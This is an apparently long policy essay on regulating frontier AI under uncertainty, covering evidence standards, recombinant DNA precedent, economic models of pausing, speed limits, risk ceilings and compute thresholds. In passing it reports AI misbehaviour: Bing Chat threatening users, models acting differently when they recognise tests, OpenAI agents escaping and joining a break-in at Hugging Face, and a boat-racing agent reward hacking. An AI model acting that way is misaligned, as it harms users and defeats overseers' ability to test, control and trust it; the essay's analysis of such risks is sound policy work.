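In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that evidence of risk may not emerge on its own, because the companies that hold much of it have reasons not to share it. They also argue that a high standard of proof can prevent that proof from ever emerging. Their main historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. Both sides of the debate over whether to act early tend to assume instead that the evidence will emerge without intervention.

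American cigarette makers set up a joint research committee in 1954 and promised to study smoking's effects on health. Ten years later the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Yet in 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets that year and barred states from demanding a stronger one. It did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

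Oil companies acted similarly. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but the company later stressed in public that the science was uncertain. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the scientific base "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues present his words and the 1965 testimony alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

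The company that builds an AI system often holds the evidence about its risks. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put suspected hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer might show the email to a jury. A company that looks for dangers and records them can therefore end up worse off in court than one that never looked. A legal duty to document risks changes this incentive, because failing to keep a record would itself break the law.

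The historical comparison is less useful for showing that the danger from AI is real. By 1964 the evidence against cigarettes was strong, and the industry was manufacturing doubt about it. The doubt about AI catastrophe is mostly genuine, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, and the heads of some AI companies publicly warn of the danger, whereas tobacco executives denied that cigarettes were harmful. Casper and colleagues also chose episodes in which the people raising the alarm turned out to be right, and they warn against assuming that everyone who asks for more evidence is trying to manufacture doubt.

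Their proposal does not depend on knowing how large the danger is. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that scientific ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation. They list 15 process measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess risks, documenting security and shutdown procedures, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for testing AI.

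Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise want much the same policies as they do. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to know when they had been reached, and that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. A later note on the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations without saying what they were. But the article also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. The main question it left open was whether governments should make companies do these things. Someone can want strong evidence before the law forbids anything and still want the law to require tests before release and reports of harm afterwards, and to protect outside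 researchers who probe models in good faith.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do even the most burdensome items on the list. They answer the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation by saying it will do so only if the information disclosed persuades lawmakers. Both replies are reasonable, though the first hardly applies to a smaller company that has made no such promises.

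A harder problem is that a company can report only what it knows. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI's monitoring flagged it, so a rule requiring prompt reports would not have given the government an earlier warning. A disclosure rule also does not settle what happens if the disclosures are alarming. Critics of AI regulation often ask for proof of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine. Hong and colleagues measured this risk, but both critics and supporters of regulation could still cite the result in their favor.

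### Building the capacity to regulate later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how, a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that the systems' military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that a competent regulator takes years to build, so a government that starts once the danger is plain will be too late.

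A preview of Winter and Bullock's essay included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of this kind of AI would probably outweigh its risks. They omit it from the published version and concede that there is no scientifically certain way to tell, although they still rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The omission widens the essay's appeal, because a reader who expects disaster can accept the other four assumptions.

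Winter and Bullock's practical programme overlaps with the list from Casper and colleagues, but puts more weight on the government's own abilities: staff who understand frontier models, public testing institutes, secure channels for confidential reports, and standards for protecting model weights. Economists have a formal method for valuing open choices, but Winter and Bullock rely on the informal idea. They would have governments spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would repay the money many times over. That reasoning would justify almost any programme that someone believes might help. The supply of experts is also limited, and governments would be competing for them with companies that can offer many times the salary.

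Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, which is fair for the disclosure rules but optimistic for the audits. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They calculate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, and they say no affected company objected to the basic idea. But the emails would have had to include safety test results and a description of the company's security, which take work to produce. The added cost would be small for companies that already do this work and larger for the rest. Audits cost more, as Winter and Bullock admit, and they call the burden "fairly minimal" only if the rules are well designed and protect trade secrets. They give no dollar figure for any of these measures.

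Opponents of regulation worry instead that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that he "can't promise" they won't. Governments can also lose the capacity to regulate. The Commerce Department's proposal ended when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. One reader of Bullock's article added that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which makes it harder for the agency to keep expert staff.

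Another reader pointed out the main gap, which is that creating the option to regulate is easier than deciding when to use it. Winter and Bullock propose that governments regulate "if it becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but the history of tobacco shows that a determined industry can delay that clarity for a long time. They mention a partial remedy, a rule that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. People who disagree about whether a dangerous result will ever appear may still agree on what should be done if it does.

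### Recombinant DNA: starting strict and loosening

Biologists once took precautions before they had evidence of harm, then relaxed them as evidence came in. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to join genes from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which is called recombinant DNA. Nobody had been harmed, but the bacterium they used, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut, and some scientists feared that it might carry dangerous genes out of the laboratory.

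In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, in the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and inserting DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses. They acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk from very little data. The voluntary pause seems to have held. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched each experiment's estimated hazard.

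The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The guidelines rated containment on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory that followed good practices, to P4, a sealed building with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain known as K-12, to strains that researchers had weakened so that no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed a higher level on one or both scales, and NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

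The rules hindered research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare establishment, to find a laboratory with strict enough containment. Specialists in infectious disease had already concluded, at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that K-12, weakened by decades in laboratories, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested the risk directly. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest level of containment in 1980, and loosened the rules again in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been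 a mistake.

NIH could loosen the rules gradually partly because it had written them so that it could move one class of experiments down a level and leave the rest alone. It could do this by amending its own guidelines, and no statute prevented it, because Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. NIH also had the expertise to judge the results and could withdraw a grant from anyone who ignored it. No US agency has comparable power over frontier AI. Its developers are privately funded, and Bengio and colleagues report that these companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A pause costs such a company far more than it cost a university laboratory in 1974, when the biotechnology industry barely existed.

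Biologists could also get clearer evidence than AI developers can. Rowe and Martin could test the feared event itself, on mice in a sealed laboratory, and K-12 was the same organism in 1980 as in 1976. A clean result for one AI model is much weaker evidence about the more capable model that replaces it a few months later, and models, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when they recognise a test. Biologists could also rely on a crippled strain if bacteria escaped the laboratory. AI developers have no good equivalent, because OpenAI's agents got out using the same abilities that make agents useful.

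The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off its agenda, but AI regulators cannot leave out misuse. Years of DNA experiments without an accident reassured people about accidents, but a similar record in AI training would be little evidence of what a malicious user might do after release. A legislature could still copy much of what the NIH did by creating an expert agency, requiring stricter precautions for riskier work, and letting the agency revise them. But it cannot supply a test whose result still holds for next year's model, and without one, a regulator that began with strict rules would struggle to show that relaxing them was safe.

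## What do economic models say about regulating while still learning?

A regulator who does not know whether a training run is dangerous can permit it, ban it, or delay it while trying to find out. Delaying it has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

An illustration with invented numbers shows when that value exceeds the cost of delay. Suppose that training causes a catastrophe with probability 2 percent and otherwise yields a benefit of 100. Waiting a year shrinks all later gains and losses by 10 percent, because people would rather have benefits sooner. During that year, tests detect a dangerous case with probability *q*, and they never give a false alarm. If they detect danger, the regulator blocks the run and nothing is gained or lost. With a catastrophe that costs 3,000, the two choices are worth:

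train now: 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 38

wait: 0.9 × [98 − 0.02 × (1 − *q*) × 3,000] = 34.2 + 54*q*

The loss from delay is 3.8 and the information is worth 54*q*, so waiting is better when *q* exceeds 3.8/54, or about 7 percent. The same calculation gives a different result for smaller catastrophes.

| Cost of catastrophe | Train now | Wait a year | Waiting wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 38 | 34.2 + 54*q* | *q* is above about 7% |
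| 1,000 | 78 | 70.2 + 18*q* | *q* is above about 43% |
| 400 | 90 | 81 + 7.2*q* | Never |

In the last row, waiting is worth 88.2 even with a perfect test, less than the 90 from training now. The probability of catastrophe is 2 percent in every row, so two people who agree on it can still disagree about waiting if they differ on the size of the loss or on what people would learn during the delay. A pause in which nobody improves the tests has a *q* near zero and is worth less than training now in all three rows.

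If the loss from a catastrophe is 6,000, training now is worth −22 and the regulator would not permit it today. A clean test result would justify going ahead later only if the tests catch at least 18 percent of dangerous cases. False alarms lower the value of waiting. With a loss of 3,000 and tests that catch 20 percent of dangerous cases, waiting is worth 45 and training now is worth 38. If the tests also wrongly block one safe run in ten, waiting is worth only 36.2, and training now is better.

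### Learning by waiting

In the illustration, the regulator waits once, for a year, and *q* is given. Economists have built fuller models that treat the pace as a continuous choice and specify where the learning comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster causes damage in every sector that uses the technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become by then, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

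Society learns in this model because each year without a disaster is mildly good news. In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming at all, and if one is coming it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, the 20 percent falls to about 19 percent after one uneventful year, 13 percent after ten and 8 percent after twenty. A sector should switch once its extra output for the year exceeds its expected loss:

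expected loss = chance a disaster is coming × yearly rate at which it arrives × chance the sector is stuck × value lost if stuck

The least harmful sectors pass this test first and the most harmful ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one grows at 2 percent.

If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly in sectors where the damage would exceed the output. A technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner.

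In this model, companies that bear only part of the damage switch to the new technology too early. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it cannot set separate taxes, it can ban the technology in the most hazardous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others.

The 40-year figure is an example, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors would be stuck after a disaster and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They also assume that the chance of a disaster becoming apparent does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Society therefore loses no information by holding back, which may make holding back look better than it is. This assumption is defensible for the use of AI across an economy, since researchers can discover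 many kinds of misuse without mass adoption. It fits training less well, because the dangers of a model that nobody has trained are unlikely to become clear just with time.

### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) reverses this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that harm comes to light only when people use AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out after the first period equals the share of the economy that adopted it, so discovery is certain only with full adoption.

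Suppose, for illustration, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI does damage of 5, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A regulator who could never learn anything would allow AI only if the chance of harm were below 20 percent. With learning, Gans's payoffs imply these rates of adoption in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning, adoption reversible | Learning, adoption irreversible |
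|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | Full | Full | 54% |
| 21% | None | Full | 47% |
| 25% | None | Full | None |

If AI has a 25 percent chance of being harmful, adopting it in the first period loses 0.25 on average (1 − 0.25 × 5). But there is a 75 percent chance that it proves harmless, in which case its second-period benefit is worth 0.9. Early adoption therefore gains 0.425 on average over both periods (0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25), so even a pessimist should adopt early to learn whether AI is harmful. If society cannot undo adoption, an optimist keeps AI out of half the economy to avoid being stuck with it there, a mild pessimist adopts it in half the economy to learn whether it is harmful, and a stronger pessimist doesn't adopt it at all.

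Gans concludes in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) that governments should encourage small experiments that expose harms while the damage is containable, instead of pausing development. He considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he compares to the harms of earlier information technology. He also assumes that damage scales with adoption, so a trial in 5 percent of the economy does 5 percent of the harm of full adoption. But an AI system that helps one user make a pathogen could do all of its harm in a trial of any size.

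Still, some dangers do seem to emerge only in use. OpenAI learned by running its agents that hundreds of them would join a break-in, and Hugging Face suffered part of the harm. Whether to follow Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman depends on whether laboratory tests can find the danger and whether the exposure can be undone. A limited release of a model on the developer's own servers is closer to Gans's reversible case, and published weights belong in the last column of the table.

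### Speed limits

In both models, the company and the regulator learn the same things at the same time. In reality, the company usually knows more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies what a regulator can do without knowing what the company will learn, or how quickly.

The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm a company imposes on others. To see how a tax can fail, suppose that each step of development brings a gain of 10 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, society loses 1,000, of which the company bears 100. Society should stop when the chance of danger exceeds about 1 percent, but the company will continue until it exceeds about 9 percent. A tax of 5 per step lowers the company's limit to about 4.5 percent. A company that puts the chance of danger at 4 percent pays the tax and continues, and society expects to lose about 30 on every step.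 As long as nothing goes wrong, the company becomes slightly more confident that the technology is safe and keeps going.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that it can lead to losses of any size under rules without a hard limit. A tax of about 9 would prevent it in this example, but to set that tax the regulator must know the company's possible gains and losses, as well as its beliefs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that taxes fall short because regulators cannot observe developers' expectations. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then approve or withdraw the system based on the trial's results.

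Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a hard quota, which lets the company develop freely up to a limit and no further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to a world where people learn both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows today. The company pays nothing for going up to the cap and may choose to go more slowly. When new information arrives, the regulator sets the next cap.

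They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that it secures the highest payoff for society when the company's private knowledge and motives are as unfavourable as they could be. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot do better than its own preferred path, which the cap achieves. If the company knows more and goes slower than the cap, it has a reason to be careful. That reason applies even more strongly to society, which is less keen on the technology than the company is, so the company's private knowledge can only help.

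The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has reason to abandon it partway through. This is useful because a company has little reason to follow a rule it expects the government to drop.

The proof depends on the company being keener than society to develop the technology. That is plausible for a developer in a race, but a company that fears lawsuits might hold back a technology that society would want, and a cap would not correct that. The guarantee also holds for a regulator who does not know what the company knows, but not for one who is deeply uncertain about the danger itself. To find its own preferred path, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful and a value for the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In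 June 2026, a month before the break-ins at Hugging Face, they wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that the world might still be some distance from needing any policy action.

### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

In the models so far, waiting helps because it reveals whether the danger is real. Waiting can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), works out how much time they would need. He starts from two promises that people make when they propose to slow frontier AI. The first is a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe in any month. The second is a development deadline, which limits how late each advance may arrive, so that a rival cannot take the lead. A regulator can keep both promises only if safety research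 is productive enough.

Gan takes his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A company going at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for research that makes its models more capable and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

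The danger at any moment is a hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the hazard for the current model and all later ones. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate rather than a probability.

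The conflict between the two promises comes out in a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would bring catastrophe within about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Dividing a number by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
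3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at what Gan calls the fitted productivity, his central figure for how much such research achieves. All of them together take 17.2 months (the small discrepancy comes from rounding).
4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

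If research is only half as productive as the fitted value, the halvings take more than 34 months and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The regulator must then loosen the ceiling, extend the deadline, or find a way to improve the research or the final model.

Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a company that spends 30 months on safety alone has no computing power left to build the final model. Gan therefore describes a policy that would work, in which the company uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same research takes one eighth of the total instead of one half, and the rest goes into more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Most of the difference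 between the two figures arises because the first leaves out the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which requires one more halving. Gan's results do not show whether another policy could work at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. The 75 percent chance at full speed assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so the comparison, if anything, understates the policy's benefit. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years, because the company serves nobody until month 30. A regulator with evidence that productivity is at least the fitted value could choose a version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research. That version also leaves a risk of 8 percent but gives up only 4.1 percent of services over five years.

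The risk falls to 8 percent because, under this policy, the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. If the hazard sat at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The total risk under a law that caps the danger at 1 or 2 percent a month likewise depends on how many months the danger lasts.

### How far to trust the numbers

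The inputs to this scenario are judgements by one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, the year of permitted delay and the number of companies. It also judged that strict outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a year-long pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the cut. The fitted productivity is that a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how safety research affects the chance of catastrophe, so a regulator would have no clear way to show that the true figure is above 0.69 times this value.

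Other forecasters see much less risk. Gan cites one group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When he reruns the scenario with figures in this range, he lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so the minimum productivity does not change. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the final hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. In a slower scenario, where development takes 36 months at full speed, the minimum falls to 0.50, but the loss of five-year services under the workable policy rises to 43 percent.

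The result also relies on safety knowledge carrying over from weak models to strong ones. If half of it becomes useless as models advance, a company that does its safety research first needs its research to be more productive than the fitted value to keep both promises. The best time to pause may also change. In the main scenario, a year-long pause for safety research helps most at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of early knowledge is lost and research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is about nine months in, and the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent. Both assumptions are reasonable, since researchers can study a dangerous behaviour more easily once a model shows it.

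Gan says that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and that he checked its output himself. Readers can verify the central argument by hand, because it needs only the five steps above. The same logic applies with different numbers, because any ceiling that later models would otherwise exceed requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and a deadline limits the time to acquire it.

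### Fixing the danger or fixing the date

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control something like pollution when the regulator does not know how much controlling it will cost. A tax fixes the price of emitting each tonne but leaves the total emitted uncertain, while a quota fixes the total but leaves the cost uncertain. The regulator should choose the one whose remaining uncertainty would do less harm.

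Gan draws the same contrast between rules for AI. A risk ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary. Under his ceiling, a company falls 25 months behind its full-speed schedule if safety research turns out half as productive as the fitted value, and 52 months behind if it turns out a quarter as productive. A rule that sets how a company divides its computing power fixes the delay and lets the risk vary. If the law requires 25 percent for safety research and leaves 7.7 percent for capability research, development finishes in month 30 whatever the safety research achieves. If it achieves nothing, a catastrophe is 5.4 percentage points more likely under this rule than at full speed, because the company spends longer running each dangerous model.

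People who want to slow AI down therefore have to choose between an uncertain delay and an uncertain risk. Someone who most fears losing control of AI should prefer a rule that limits the risk to a set level, even if no one knows how long the delay will be. Someone who mainly fears that China will overtake the United States should prefer a rule with known dates and accept that the risk is unknown. Bills that promise both safety and continued leadership implicitly assume that safety research is productive.

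### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a rival who reacts. Acemoglu and Lensman model one society choosing its own pace, and Gan represents the rival as a fixed 12-month limit. A real competitor might speed up if it sees the leader slow down, or it might slow down too because it faces less pressure. If it speeds up, the 12 months shrink and the required productivity rises. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a race among companies that determines the pace, but the calculation above does not use it.

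The models also assume that companies obey. Koh and Sanguanmoo set an infinite penalty for breaking their speed limit, so nobody breaks it. Gan assumes compliance too, though he points out that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. Much work counts as both, so a company that must devote 25 percent to safety could meet part of the requirement by relabelling what it already does. If the law limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the company can also recover its speed by buying more chips.

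The most serious omission for a regulator is that nobody can observe the hazard. A risk ceiling requires an assessor to distinguish, say, a 1.2 percent chance that a company will cause a catastrophe this month from a 2.4 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that no realistic track record could reveal which assessors estimate such small probabilities accurately. In Gan's arithmetic, an assessor who understates the hazard by half lets the company skip one halving of the hazard, which saves it about three months of all-out safety research and leaves the final model twice as dangerous as the law allows. A statute would have to cap something officials can measure, such as training compute or a test result, and it would limit the danger only to the extent that the measure tracks the danger.

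## Which training runs should a rule cover?

Most drafters of frontier AI laws have chosen training compute as their proxy for danger. Compute is easy to count, and developers know it before a run starts. But it is only loosely related to danger, and several technical trends are weakening that relationship.

### Rules that stand in for a purpose

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people could disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. "Vehicle" is a proxy for whatever the rule-maker wanted to prevent. If she wanted to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If she wanted to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because anyone can carry a speaker in on foot. New inventions, such as drones, add cases she never considered.

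A crude rule can still be the better one, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in 1991. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour punishes some safe drivers and spares some dangerous ones. But a driver can read a speedometer and an officer can prove a speed, while both would have to guess what an order to "drive safely" requires.

Winter and Bullock use both examples in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, their term for a rule's reliance on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrowed the term from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would earn them by racing. The agent never finished the course because it scored more by circling in one spot and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it did so.

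The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in a similar way. Record companies and the makers of taping equipment had argued for years over whether taping music at home was legal. Congress compromised by letting people make as many copies as they liked but adding a royalty to the price of any machine that made digital copies. Lawmakers expected the digital audio tape recorder to become a standard household appliance, and they wrote elaborate rules for "digital audio recording devices". The Act defined such a device by its ability to copy a "digital musical recording", a term that excluded any recording stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a computer's hard drive.

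The digital tape recorder never caught on. People instead copied music to their computers, and from there to an early mp3 player called the Rio. The record industry's trade association sued the Rio's maker for not complying with the Act. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for the maker because the Rio copied music only from hard drives, which did not count as digital musical recordings under the Act's definition. The judges acknowledged that their ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing the music through a computer, but they followed its plain wording. By Winter and Bullock's count, the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

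Congress had written its definition too narrowly, based on a guess about which machine would matter. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it passed the first US law on driverless cars. It defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

Lawmakers can sometimes write a rule without using a proxy. The Sherman Antitrust Act bans combinations "in restraint of trade", and judges have worked out what that means over more than a century of cases. If a law banned "training that risks catastrophe", judges would have few cases to learn from, and they would learn the most from cases where a catastrophe had already happened.

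### The case for counting compute

The main argument for basing a rule on training compute is that compute tracks capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls predictably as training compute grows. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal, and more people come to depend on it.

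Compute also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so before training because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company can confirm the total from its own records without seeing the developer's code or data. Developers also have a reason not to cut compute just to stay below a threshold, since they would end up with a weaker model unless they found better methods. A high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, and of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million.

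Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. If the correlation at each link were 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

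### The figures in the laws

Drafters have mostly settled on two figures, a factor of ten apart.

| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain security |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and test results |
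| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model, with disclosure duties for its developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model; duties depend on the developer's size |
| Senate bill on federal oversight (2025) | 10^26 | The system comes under the bill |
| Anthropic's policy framework | 10^25 | Testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, if the company is also large enough |

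The EU figure is in Article 51(2) of the Act, which Heim and Koessler quote. The FRONTIER Act's figure is in the bill's definitions, on LegiScan, and Biometric Update reports the figure for the Senate bill. Anthropic (2026) proposed 10^25 in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, together with a minimum for a company's revenue or research spending.

The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users or the quality of the training data.

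Both thresholds have fallen relative to the frontier, though neither has been amended. In July 2024, perhaps a handful of models exceeded 10^25, and no developer had officially reported one above 10^26. Europe had set its threshold at what was then the frontier, and the United States had set one above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 by April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26.

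The executive order's lower threshold for biology responded to a gap in the general one. Specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein shapes, typically need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model. But Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold works well for them, because researchers have established few scaling laws in biology, data quality matters more, and a low threshold would cover very many laboratories. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as one trained on broad data for general use. The bill would therefore seem to exclude any model, however large or dangerous, that was trained only on genetic sequences.

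### What counts towards the total

A drafter who sets a threshold of 10^26 operations also has to decide which computations count toward it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for this. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. A recital in the EU Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). The FRONTIER Act counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining.

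These choices can decide whether a law applies. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data with an older model.

| Counting method | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only (Heim and Koessler) | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning (FRONTIER Act) | 9 × 10^25 | No |
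| All three (EU AI Act) | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

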